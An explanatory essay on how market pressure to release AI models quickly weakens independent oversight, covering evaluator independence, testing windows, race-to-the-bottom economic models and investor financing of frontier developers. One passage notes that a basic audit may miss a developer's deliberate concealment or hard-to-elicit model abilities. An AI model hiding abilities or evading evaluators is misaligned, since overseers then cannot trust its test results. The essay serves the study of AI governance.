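# How market pressure for fast AI deployment weakens independent oversight of developers

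## What an overseer needs in order to judge an AI system independently

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the most capable AI models and compete to release them first. They also largely decide who may test a model before release, for how long, and how much of the results the public sees. So the people who judge whether a model is safe often depend on the company for access, money and time, while the company may lose sales as they work.

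A *developer* is a company that builds and releases AI models, and a *frontier developer* builds the most capable ones. An *overseer* is anyone whose task is to judge whether a developer's system or conduct is safe.

### The path of a model and the people along it

A developer first trains a model by using a very large number of chips to adjust its weights, the numbers inside it, on text and other data. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Staff may use the new model for their own coding and research before any customer sees it, so some of its risks arise before release. Meanwhile, the developer tests the model and then decides whether to release it, delay it or add safeguards. The system keeps changing after that, as when the developer gives it a new tool, loosens a filter or swaps one version for another. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn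 in *Frontier AI Auditing* that such changes can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks.

The safety team works most closely with the model, testing it for dangerous abilities and writing the risk assessment. Developers treat this internal work as the core of the process. The *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), published by the frontier developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes internal teams assessing what a model can do and then whether the safeguards are adequate, with outsiders confirming or supplementing their work where appropriate. The board is above the safety team and can overrule the executives, but it learns about the model mainly from them.

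An outside evaluator, such as METR or Apollo Research, is an organisation other than the developer or the state that tests models or reviews safety practices. Some evaluators now work embedded in a developer, with access close to an employee's. An auditor checks a company's claims and practices against a standard, using documents and interviews as well as tests. A regulator has legal powers but relies heavily on what companies report. The government testing institutes in Britain and the United States fall between evaluator and regulator, since they are state bodies that test models before release by agreement with the developer. Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before release. Licensed private verifiers, which some American states are introducing, may become another kind of overseer.

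Nearly all of these people get access to the model through the developer. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) that frontier companies largely control what evaluators assess, who runs the tests, who pays, what the public sees and how people interpret the results.

### External harm and first-mover advantage

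Two ideas from economics explain why that control might matter. *External harm* is damage that a firm's product does to others and that the firm does not pay for. The textbook case is a factory that pollutes a river. An AI model that helps a stranger break into a hospital's computers would be another, if the hospital could not recover its losses from the developer. *First-mover advantage* is the extra market share or profit a firm keeps because it released before its rivals. For example, customers who have built their software around one model may not bother to switch when a similar one appears a month later.

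Some invented figures show how the two combine. Suppose that releasing a month early, with less testing, brings a developer an extra $50 million and adds a 1 per cent chance of an accident that does $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million, so society as a whole loses more than the developer gains. But if the developer would have to pay only $2 billion of the damage, its own expected loss is $20 million and it comes out $30 million ahead. Part of the $50 million is also business taken from rivals and not new value, so the expected loss to society is larger still. A manager who isn't reckless and does this calculation honestly can still make a choice that is wrong for the public.

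Brundage and colleagues see a structural conflict of interest because the same company that pursues speed and market position also judges whether its system is too risky to release. One effect they mention is pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early.

### Epistemic separation

Overseers have *epistemic separation* when the developer does not control the evidence, methods or incentives that shape their judgment. ("Epistemic" means relating to knowledge.) The phrase is not an established technical term, but most of its meaning comes from settled ideas in AI governance and software engineering.

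Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, proposed a framework called ASPIRE, after its six requirements for scrutiny by outsiders: access, a searching attitude, proportionality to the risk, independence, resources and expertise. Under independence they list four matters over which a developer has to give up some control:

- **Selection and pay.** A developer that picks and pays the scrutineers can reward friendly treatment.
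- **Scope and methods.** A developer that sets the questions can put the important ones off limits.
- **Access.** Whoever grants it holds a "de-facto veto power" over the whole exercise.
- **What happens to results.** A finding that the scrutineer may not pass on cannot inform anyone's decision.

Software engineers faced the same problem much earlier, in spacecraft and weapons. The engineering body IEEE (2005) defined independent checking by three parameters in an annex to the 2004 edition of its standard 1012. Technical independence means that the checkers took no part in developing the software, form their own understanding of the problem and use their own test tools. Managerial independence means that a separate organisation runs the check, chooses what to test and how, sets its own schedule, and reports without needing the developers' approval. Financial independence means that the developers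 do not control the budget. IEEE (2025) lists a newer edition as the active standard, and NASA's *SWE-141*, the entry on independent checking in the agency's software handbook, uses the same three parameters.

An overseer can report to someone outside a project and still depend on that project for money. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a chapter on the Space Shuttle's software, describes a safety office at the Johnson Space Center that reported to the centre's director rather than the Shuttle programme, but got part of its funding from the programme. NASA has since adopted a rule that these checks must be funded and managed independently of the project under review.

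Both schemes give time less attention than it deserves. Anderljung and colleagues list it under resources, although they recommend at least six months of outside scrutiny before release for the frontier models of 2023. IEEE lets checkers set their own schedule, but the National Academies add that it has to fit within the schedule of the whole system. Being free to plan the work doesn't give a checker with ten days any more time. By fixing the release date, the developer also fixes the *testing window*, the time an evaluator has with a model before a release decision.

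The other understated condition is that an overseer should not share the developer's blind spots. IEEE wanted checkers who had not built the product, and extra tests on any shared tool in case it masked an error. An AI evaluator could meet both requirements and still employ people who trained at the same few companies, run the same public benchmarks, and grade the answers with the developer's own model. Brundage and colleagues cite groupthink, the tendency of close-knit teams to suppress doubts, as a reason for outside review, and a small profession can presumably suffer from it too. But most of the expertise comes from the industry, which limits how separate overseers can be from it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that excluding everyone with past ties to a frontier developer would probably be impractical and undesirable.

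Epistemic separation then comes to six conditions:

1. Someone other than the developer selects and pays the overseer.
2. The overseer chooses the questions and the methods.
3. The overseer has enough access to the system and the company's records to answer those questions, and the developer cannot withdraw it at will.
4. The overseer can report findings without the developer's approval.
5. The testing window is long enough for the questions.
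6. The overseer's people and tools do not share the developer's blind spots.

All six are matters of degree, and taking part in an evaluation is not enough to satisfy them. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) describe a 2025 joint exercise in which Kenya's AI Safety Institute built test tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and Britain led the testing, and no document shows that Kenya ran the models. They also found that, across twelve African evaluation projects, evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the computing power, funding or model access never had more than partial independence. This result partly follows from their definitions, since they counted reliance on a provider against independence. The Kenyan case still illustrates a practical problem, which is that an evaluator can write good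 test questions but be unable to run them on the model again the next year.

### Separation and distance

An overseer cannot meet all six conditions just by keeping far away from the developer. A critic with no access owes the developer nothing, which suits the first condition, but knows very little. The third condition favors someone more like a member of the safety team, who knows a great deal but depends on the developer for salary, promotion and permission to speak.

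Engineers have tried several mixtures. IEEE described five common forms and graded the independence of each:

| Form | Who does the checking | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | A separate organisation that reports to the lead contractor | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organisation working side by side with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
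| Internal | The developer's staff, preferably not those who built the software | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's staff, checking mainly that colleagues follow procedure | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

Even in the classical form, which regulations and standards generally require where a software error could kill people, checkers work closely with the developers so that findings reach them quickly. The US Air Force told the National Academies that the farther a checking team was from daily development, the later its findings arrived. It also believed that the presence of a capable team made developers more careful. This is one service's experience, not a measurement, but it is consistent with the engineers' preference for checkers who work nearby and answer to someone else. The AI industry's embedded evaluators are outsiders, so they are closer to IEEE's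 integrated form, provided the developer does not control their budget.

Sawaf (2026), in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, reaches a similar view from philosophy. Sawaf argues that whoever judges an AI system must be structurally outside both the system and the company that runs it, but should stay connected to the system while it runs, much as bank supervisors and financial auditors have access inside the firms they examine. Sawaf goes further and claims that self-governance is not governance at all, just as a football team that officiates its own match is not refereeing. This seems too strong for the early stages of a model's development. An internal team can find and fix a fault before any outsider knows the model exists, and IEEE kept a role for internal checking where the staff's knowledge of the system outweighs the benefits of objectivity. The comparison with refereeing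 fits the release decision much better, because someone must then decide whether the product is safe enough, and the company has a financial stake in the answer.

### An invented case: ten days with a model

Suppose a developer pays a small evaluator to find out whether a new model can carry out cyberattacks for its users. The evaluator gets ten days and an interface that accepts 1,000 queries a day. The contract lets the developer make the final edits to the public report.

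The developer chose this evaluator and will decide whether to use it again. This doesn't necessarily compromise any single test, and a fixed fee does less harm than one that depends on the outcome, but a reader cannot tell how hard the evaluator tried to find problems.

An overseer needs to choose for itself what to test and how. If the developer asks an evaluator to test only for cyberattacks, the report won't cover biological weapons or the version of the model that staff already use inside the company. If the evaluator also uses the developer's standard test set, the tests will omit any kind of attack the developer didn't think of.

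*Access and time.* Together, these limit how many attacks an evaluator can try. An evaluator with ten days and 1,000 queries a day might spend two days setting up and two writing up, which leaves six days and 6,000 queries. If a realistic attack takes ten queries, that allows 600 attempts. If the true success rate were 1 in 200, the chance that all 600 would fail is 0.995 to the power of 600, or about 5 per cent. So if none succeeds, the evaluator can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below roughly 1 in 200. A rate of 1 in 200 would still mean 500 successes if users made 100,000 such attempts after release. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 attempts without a success, or 300 days at the same query limit. The result also applies only to attempts like those in the test. It does not cover a skilled attacker with months to spare, or a thief who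 runs a stolen copy without the filters.

A reader might think there is a 20 per cent chance that an AI system has a serious flaw, and expect a ten-day test to catch such a flaw half the time and never raise a false alarm. If the evaluator decides what the report says, a clean report lowers the reader's estimate to about 11 per cent (0.10 divided by 0.90). If the developer deletes every bad finding, the report will be clean whether or not the system is flawed, so the estimate stays at 20 per cent. The reader does not know whether the developer deletes bad findings, so their estimate ends up somewhere between the two.

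*Blind spots.* Nothing in the contract deals with them. Whether the evaluator's staff think differently from the developer's is down to luck and hiring.

A successful attack would have been strong evidence regardless of who paid for the test, because others could repeat it, but the developer could have edited it out of the report. The clean report shows only that 600 attempts of certain kinds, made over six days through the developer's interface, produced no successful attack, and that the developer approved the wording. It is not grounds for calling the model safe or for believing that the company follows its own safety rules.

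The hypothetical evaluator falls short of even the lowest of the four levels of assurance that Brundage and colleagues propose. That level typically takes a few weeks or more and includes access to several versions of the model, the option of switching off safety filters, and some internal documents. They roughly estimate that it costs $300,000 to $600,000, and they still expect it to miss deliberate concealment and any ability that takes sophisticated effort to draw out. The next level takes months, adds interviews with staff across the company, and might cost $1 million or more. It can catch cherry-picked test results and gaps between a company's policy and its practice.

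A different contract would help the hypothetical evaluator more than extra time. Ten more days of testing would lower the upper bound on the success rate to about 1 in 530, but the developer could still delete whatever the evaluator found in those days. Giving the evaluator full editorial control, which *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* treats as part of the minimum for independence, would take no testing time. The developer can fairly ask to keep trade secrets and working attack instructions out of print, and a narrow right to redact them would meet that need.

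## Why competition makes early release pay even when testing works

A developer could decide not to wait for a test result even if the evaluator met all six conditions for epistemic separation and the test caught every unsafe model. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, built a small economic model of that decision. In their model, nobody cheats and the test can be perfect, but two competing firms may both release without testing.

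### One firm with an imperfect test

The model has two periods. A firm has an AI system that is unsafe with probability λ. It can release the system in period 1, or spend period 1 testing and decide in period 2 whether to release. For each period on the market, a safe system earns the firm a profit of 1 and brings consumers a benefit of C. All amounts are measured in units of one period's profit. An unsafe system causes an accident as soon as it is released. The accident does damage D to society. The firm pays L of that damage in liability and then withdraws the system.

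The test never flags a safe system, and it catches an unsafe one with probability β (beta). The weight the firm puts on the second period compared with the first is δ (delta). If δ is 1, the two periods count equally.

Releasing immediately is worth (1−λ)(1+δ) − λL to the firm. Testing first is worth δ[(1−λ) − λ(1−β)L]. If the firm tests, it gives up the first period's profit but bears the accident loss L only if the test misses the fault.

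If the system has a 10 per cent chance of being unsafe, the liability is 10, and the two periods have equal weight, releasing at once is worth 1.8 − 1 = 0.8. Testing first is worth β − 0.1, where β is the share of unsafe systems the test catches. The firm therefore tests only if the test catches more than 90 per cent of unsafe systems. It would skip a test that catches 80 per cent, even though that test would cut the chance of an accident from 10 per cent to 2 per cent.

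Higher risk makes testing more attractive only if the test is good enough. Choi and colleagues show that when β, the share of unsafe systems the test catches, is below δ/(1+δ), the firm never tests first at any level of risk. This threshold is one half when the periods count equally. The firm skips the test because release also reveals whether the system is safe, does so with certainty, and earns a period's profit if it is. With a liability of 10 and a test that catches 40 per cent of unsafe systems, testing first is profitable only when the risk is below 14.3 per cent. Releasing at once is profitable up to 16.7 per cent, and more profitable than testing first at every level of risk below that. Above 16.7 per cent the firm drops the product, so the test never changes its decision.

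With a test that catches 80 per cent, the firm releases at once if the risk is below 11.1 per cent, tests first if it is between 11.1 and 33.3 per cent, and gives up on anything riskier.

A weak test can be irrelevant even to a firm that has no competitor yet. This depends heavily on the firm being able to withdraw a bad system after one accident. Choi and colleagues note that release loses its value as an experiment if the technology can't be withdrawn, and a developer can't recall model weights once it has published them.

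### The right liability for one firm

It might seem that the firm should pay for all the damage it does, so that L equals D. In this model that would make it too cautious. The firm would bear the whole cost of an accident but keep only part of the benefit of a safe product, since consumers get C and the firm gets 1. Its choice matches the best one for society when the two sides are scaled down equally, which gives:

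L = D/(1+C)

If consumers gain three times what the firm earns and an accident causes damage of 40, the right liability is 40/4 = 10. If liability is lower, the firm takes too many risks, and if it is higher, the firm holds back products that would be worth releasing on balance.

The formula is more useful for explaining the incentive than for setting a penalty. A court would need to know the damage and the benefit to consumers, and both are hard to estimate for a technology that has never had a large accident. The defendant would also need to be able to pay, and a company worth $500 billion that does $2 trillion of damage could pay for at most a quarter of it, whatever its legal liability.

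### Two firms with a perfect test

Suppose the firm now has an identical competitor and the test is perfect, so β is 1. With the same 10 per cent risk and liability of 10, a firm with no competitor would test first, because testing first is worth 0.9 and immediate release is worth 0.8. Any rush to release must therefore be due to competition.

Choi and colleagues describe the competition with two more numbers. The first, ρ (rho), measures how closely the two firms' risks are related. At 0 the risks are independent, and at 1 either both systems are safe or neither is. They expect a positive value because companies build their systems in similar ways. The second, k, is the share of the market that a firm keeps in period 2 if it releases first and its system is safe. A late rival gets the rest. Firms that release in the same period split the market equally. They suggest k might be well above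 one half because users' conversations help to improve a model, a better model speeds up work on the next one, and customers are slow to switch.

Two quantities determine what happens:

- E = (1−λ) − λL, the profit expected from releasing an untested system for one period.
- S = (1−λ)² + ρλ(1−λ), the probability that both firms' systems are safe.

In an illustrative case where λ = 0.1, L = 10, ρ = 0.5 and δ = 1, E is −0.1 and S is 0.855. The product loses money on average in its first period if the firm doesn't test it.

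If the rival waits and this firm waits too, both test, and they split the market equally in period 2 if both systems are safe. If this firm releases first, it takes the expected loss E now and has a share k of the market in period 2 instead of half. Its net gain from releasing first is E + δS(k−½).

If the rival releases, a firm that also releases takes half the market in period 1, and so half of the expected loss. In period 2 it has half the market instead of 1−k, which is again a difference of k−½. Its gain from releasing is therefore E/2 + δS(k−½). So a rival's release makes a firm more willing to release, partly because the two share the early loss.

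The full payoffs to each firm are:

| First mover's later share | Both wait | Release alone | Wait while the rival releases | Both release | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.473 | 0.415 | 0.430 | 0.423 | Both wait |
| 60% | 0.473 | 0.458 | 0.387 | 0.423 | Each does what it expects the other to do |
| 70% | 0.473 | 0.544 | 0.302 | 0.423 | Both release |

Whatever its rival does, a firm does better by waiting at 55 per cent and by releasing at 70 per cent. At 70 per cent, both firms therefore skip a perfect test, and each ends up with 0.423 instead of 0.473. Economists call this a *race to the bottom*, an outcome in which rivals all release earlier or with less care than they would jointly prefer. The table is consistent with Choi and colleagues' general rule that a race is certain once δS(k−½) is larger than the expected first-period loss, and possible once it is larger than half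 that loss. Here the loss is 0.1, and the three values of δS(k−½) are 0.043, 0.086 and 0.171.

In the middle case, at 60 per cent, a firm will wait if it trusts its rival to wait, but will launch if it expects its rival to launch. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by fear of missing out, and it greatly widens the range of conditions under which firms race. Reliable news that the rival is still testing would prevent this race, but it would not prevent one at 70 per cent, where each firm wants to release even if it knows that the other is waiting.

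The liability of 10 is exactly right for a single firm if C is 3 and D is 40. With those figures, society gets 3.38 from the race, but would have got 3.78 if both firms had tested. So a perfect test and a well-chosen liability can solve the problem for one firm and still fail to solve it when two firms compete.

Raising the liability to 12.5 could still stop this particular race, because waiting then becomes the better choice at 70 per cent whatever the rival does. The increase costs a careful firm nothing, since the test is perfect and a firm that uses it never pays the penalty. With an imperfect test, a firm might test thoroughly, release in good faith and still face the penalty.

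Similar technology also makes a race more likely, because a lead is worth most when the rival's product is safe and will compete later. The effect is small in this example, where going from unrelated risks to identical ones lowers the share that guarantees a race from 62.3 to 61.1 per cent. The size of the first mover's advantage matters much more, so Choi and colleagues suggest ways to reduce it, such as public support for open-weight models. They think direct regulation may be needed where fear of missing out drives the race.

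Better tests don't steadily reduce the problem either. When Choi and colleagues varied the test's accuracy, greater accuracy usually made a race to the bottom more likely over some range and less likely over another, and in one set of cases it always made a race more likely. Greater accuracy can have this effect because a race to the bottom exists only if the firms would jointly do better by waiting, and a good test makes waiting worthwhile.

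### Waiting for a rival to go first

Competition can also make firms too slow. Suppose the two firms' risks are identical (ρ = 1), so that one firm's release shows whether the other's product is safe. The systems have a 13 per cent chance of being unsafe, the test catches only 75 per cent of unsafe systems, and the first mover keeps 55 per cent of the later market. Liability is still 10 and the periods count equally.

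If both firms release at once, each expects 0.22. But a firm that waits while its rival releases expects 0.39, because it learns from the rival's release whether its own product is safe and then takes 45 per cent of the market. A firm that releases while the other waits expects only 0.05. Both therefore wait, rely on their mediocre tests, and get 0.15 each, which is less than the 0.22 they would have expected if both had released.

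Competition can make firms hold back too much, which Choi and colleagues call insufficient entry, just as it can make them race. In their model, with the first mover's advantage fixed at a moderate level, firms go from racing to holding back too much as the risk rises. At the highest risks, neither firm releases in the first period, which is also what they would have chosen by agreement.

"Insufficient" here means too little for the firms' joint profit. In this example, early release by both firms is better for society only if the damage from an accident is less than about 11.9 times the total benefit a safe product brings each period. For a system that could cause a catastrophe, a standoff in which everyone waits may be good for society, even though nobody intended it.

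The standoff also requires that the first-mover advantage be small and that a rival's failures be visible and informative. A company can learn a lot when a competitor's chatbot insults customers. It learns much less if users discover a dangerous ability months later, or if the competitor keeps the incident quiet.

### More firms and a shared catastrophe

In the model so far, a firm loses only from its own accidents. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a catastrophe that would hit everyone. In this model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI leads to disaster.

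If the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry spends more of them on speed and the risk of disaster goes up. Below a critical market size, a firm expects to gain if AGI is achieved, but above it, firms race even though the expected value is negative.

Some invented figures illustrate that last result. Suppose that AGI brings disaster with probability 40 per cent, that every firm loses 60 in a disaster whether or not it took part, and that the winner of a race that ends safely gets 100. Two equally matched firms each expect 0.5 × 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 60 = 6. Five firms each expect 12 − 24 = −12, so all five would prefer that nobody built AGI. But a firm that drops out leaves the other four racing and expects −24. It stays in because a disaster would hurt it either way, and racing at least gives it a chance at the prize. (The example fixes the risk at 40 per cent, but in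 the actual model the risk rises with the number of firms, which makes matters worse.) Dziuda gives essentially this explanation in a summary by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), and her co-author Bueno de Mesquita adds that it may explain why some AI executives call for regulation of an industry in which they are investing billions.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by treating development as an investment that a firm can time. It finds a "suicide region" in which firms deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by it. Its results on liability are more encouraging, since liability can deter unsafe release even when the possible damage is existential. Verification, meaning checks on what rivals are doing, slows the race during development but makes the last stage less stable.

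In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more money for each firm always brings AGI sooner, but it raises the risk only when the number of firms exceeds the critical size. With fewer firms, extra resources can make AGI safer, because each firm has more to spend on safety as well as speed. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk if only two or three firms were racing.

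A firm can also gain by committing to restrict itself. If it can convince its rivals that it will move more slowly and spend more on safety, they should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. Convincing them is difficult. A press release won't be enough, but independent verification presumably could be, which would give a developer a commercial reason to want an overseer that its rivals trust.

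Gan (2026) calculates in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that if one company slowed down, the others would only partly follow, and that one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule for everyone. Gan studies three companies during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. If the companies race, the period lasts 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75 per cent. Under a common rule on how much computing power goes to research, the period would last 69 months and the probability would be about 4 per cent.

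The 18 months and the 75 per cent are inputs that Gan took from a worked scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then adjusted how strongly companies respond to the contest until racing at that speed was their best choice. No such adjustment works when Gan assumes a takeoff shorter than about 13 months. The calculation therefore shows how much a common rule might achieve if companies are racing and the scenario is right, but it doesn't show that they are racing.

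In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model, such an agreement can lower the risk of catastrophe by making companies put more effort into safety, but it does not slow them down, because each still gains as much as before by being faster. Making every company spend a quarter of its computing power on safety would lower the probability of catastrophe only to about 54 per cent. The model assumes that audits cannot delay a release, whereas an auditor with the power to hold up a launch would in effect limit speed.

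### Earlier models and conflicting results

The idea that racing erodes safety goes back at least to a 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses once how much of it to sacrifice for safety. The team with the most capability left wins, and its level of safety determines the chance of a disaster that would be equally bad for all. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds losing to a rival. At 0, the team doesn't care who wins as long as the result is safe, and at 1, it considers losing as bad as disaster.

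Under these rules, safety runs from 0 to 1, and full safety sets a team back by one unit of capability. If two teams know each other's capability, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is only 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40 per cent. Two evenly matched teams both choose zero safety because neither has a lead.

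The 2016 three-author model and the model by Choi and colleagues explain different kinds of corner-cutting. In the earlier model, a team gives up performance to gain safety, and there is no testing or learning. In the later one, the system is already built, and safety depends on waiting long enough to learn how safe it is. An overseer who judges a company's design choices is dealing with the first problem, while one who asks for another month with a finished model is dealing with the second. The earlier model also has no equivalent of insufficient entry, because nobody in it can learn from a rival's accident.

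Theorists don't agree on whether more competitors mean more danger. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025) analyses players who each choose how far to push an unsafe activity, knowing that everyone is destroyed if they pass some unknown threshold. In this model, danger appears as soon as there are two players, but adding more makes them less reckless. A year later, Polborn and two co-authors found that more firms make an AGI race riskier. The two results are compatible because the contests have different rules, but they suggest opposite answers to a regulator deciding whether to block a merger between two AI companies. In a model of the AI supply chain, competition raises investment in safety.

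The models also differ on whether knowing more about each other makes companies safer. In Emery-Xu's *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, rivals who learn that they are far apart may race less hard, but those who learn that they are close may cut safety drastically to win. On balance, this knowledge makes the race safer, except when winning matters a great deal.

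*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) makes a stronger case for openness by modeling the race over time. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. If capability gets ahead of safety, both face a growing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. Each firm can see what the other has done and respond to it. The firms race when the danger is low and hold back when it is high, even without government intervention, because each wants to stay in business. In between, they may do either, depending on what they expect of each other. Restraint is harder to sustain when a firm can develop in secret before deployment, because it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Outside evaluators with access to the models a company uses internally could shorten that period of secrecy, although the company might object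 for that reason.

It matters a lot, then, whether companies choose once or keep adjusting to each other. Frontier developers release new models every few months and watch each other closely, which seems closer to Fudenberg and Koh's game. But that game requires firms to recognise the danger and roughly agree on its size. If one company thinks the risk is 20 per cent and another thinks it is 2 per cent, the second may race in conditions where the first would hold back.

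### People in a laboratory race

All of these results are deduced from assumed payoffs. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tests whether people actually behave this way. Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online and had pairs of them play a game as rival technology companies. Their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 players in 172 pairs.

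In each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned a player more in the round itself: 2.4 units instead of 1 against a Safe rival, and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round from the fifth on, so its expected length was nine rounds. The player in front at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize.

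Choosing Unsafe carried the risk of a setback, in which a player who had won or tied lost everything earned in the game. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum probability of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

The temptation to choose Unsafe is strong even at 90 per cent. Over nine rounds, two players who always choose Safe end up with 59 units each. A player who chooses Unsafe once against a rival who always chooses Safe wins the whole prize and has 110.4 units, with a 10 per cent chance of losing them, which averages out to about 99. If both players choose Unsafe throughout, each can expect only about 7.

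The main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60 per cent. A player's general willingness to take risks, measured with a choice of gambles before the race, also did not predict how often that player chose Unsafe. The researchers added the 10 per cent group later, after seeing that behaviour differed from their original model. Players in that group chose Unsafe somewhat more often, according to the regression and the paper's discussion, but one figure caption gives the opposite direction.

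The finding in the title came from further analysis of the data afterwards. The clearest pattern was that players imitated their rivals. In a regression without interaction terms, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen it in the previous round. This fits the case in the two-firm model where each company does what it expects the other to do.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048) and lost significance when the researchers left out each player's first move (p = 0.113). When a player had just chosen Unsafe, being ahead slightly raised the estimated odds of choosing it again. In the preregistered type of analysis, the effects of the rival's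 last move and the player's position both fell just short of significance. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that each choice depends on the whole history of the game, so the regression doesn't show that one move caused the next.

The experiment could not have shown that competition makes people less careful, because every player had a rival. Showing that would require a comparison group that developed alone or raced for a smaller prize. Players who chose Unsafe also risked only their own winnings, whereas the main concern with AI is damage to people outside the company. Players might be more careful if a setback also took money from a stranger, or less careful if the stranger bore most of the loss, but the experiment tested neither case.

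It also had no evaluator and no test that a player could wait for. It therefore offers little evidence on whether a company would skip a good test to release a month earlier, which is the choice that Choi and colleagues model. Their answer depends on the later market share that a first mover keeps. In the worked example, both firms test if that share is 55 per cent, and neither does if it is 70 per cent. Choi and colleagues give reasons to expect a first-mover advantage but don't estimate its size for any AI company. They also mention that one of those reasons, access to data from users, is disputed. Other economists argue that this data may be worth less if rivals can get similar data or if a model soon stops learning from more of it.

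Even with a good estimate, a safety researcher who wants another month, an executive who has promised a launch date and an investor who paid for the chips would each assign different payoffs to the same choices. The models treat the company as a single player, so they leave out how these people settle their disagreements.

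## How investors' money sets the pace, and who inside the firm can resist

Investors can speed up a release without asking, because executives have a reason to hurry when their company needs new capital to pay for its next model. A safety researcher who wants to delay a launch by a month is then arguing against the company's financial plan as well as its schedule.

### From training costs to the next release

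OpenAI relies on outside money to cover its losses. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* that the company spent $34 billion in 2025 and took in $13 billion. (An IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares to the public.) OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*. Spending minus revenue is not quite the same measure as cash burned, but the amount investors and lenders have to supply has clearly grown.

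Anthropic needs investors for a different reason. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's stock market filing, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and still held $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. But it had also committed to roughly $800 billion of computing. That equals about twelve years of sales at the third-quarter rate of $16.8 billion per quarter. The payments are presumably spread over many years, and sales are growing fast, but the plan only works if sales keep growing. Other developers are making the same bet. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of data centre investment because they expect computing power to remain important.

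Some of Anthropic's capital comes from its own suppliers. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Broadcom sells it computing equipment, offers it financing to help pay for it, and bought about $1 billion of its shares in November. Google bought about $10 billion of shares, which reduced the additional financing Anthropic could request from it from $20 billion to $10 billion, subject to conditions. A supplier benefits when its customer grows fast enough to need more equipment. But strategic partners mostly hold non-voting shares, so any influence they have over the pace of development comes from their contracts and the prospect of more financing.

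How much capital a company can raise also depends on its revenue and its rank among rivals. Anthropic's revenue overtook OpenAI's in the second quarter of 2026. It raised $65 billion in May at a valuation of $965 billion, and in November Anthropic (2026) announced that it had sold 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion. That total includes extra shares that the banks had an option to buy. The sale had raised $81.3 billion before they did so. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* describes the $81.3 billion as a record, ahead of the $75 billion that SpaceX, the rocket company that also develops AI, raised in June.

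OpenAI filed confidentially to go public in June, within days of Anthropic's filing and SpaceX's first day of trading, as Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list*. Five months later, Anthropic had raised its money and OpenAI was planning to list in 2027.

The link between revenue and the next release is the least certain part of the chain. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 per cent over the third quarter, which was slow by its own standards. Mowshowitz attributes this partly to its models, because users disliked several versions of Claude Opus and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. He also mentions complaints about how Anthropic retains customers' data, and a possible seasonal dip. OpenAI said its enterprise revenue rate doubled in that quarter, which fits the idea that customers follow the better model. But EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue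 Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that the company's total annualized revenue then stayed flat for two months, and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20 per cent below its projections. So a strong release can win customers without producing the growth that investors were promised.

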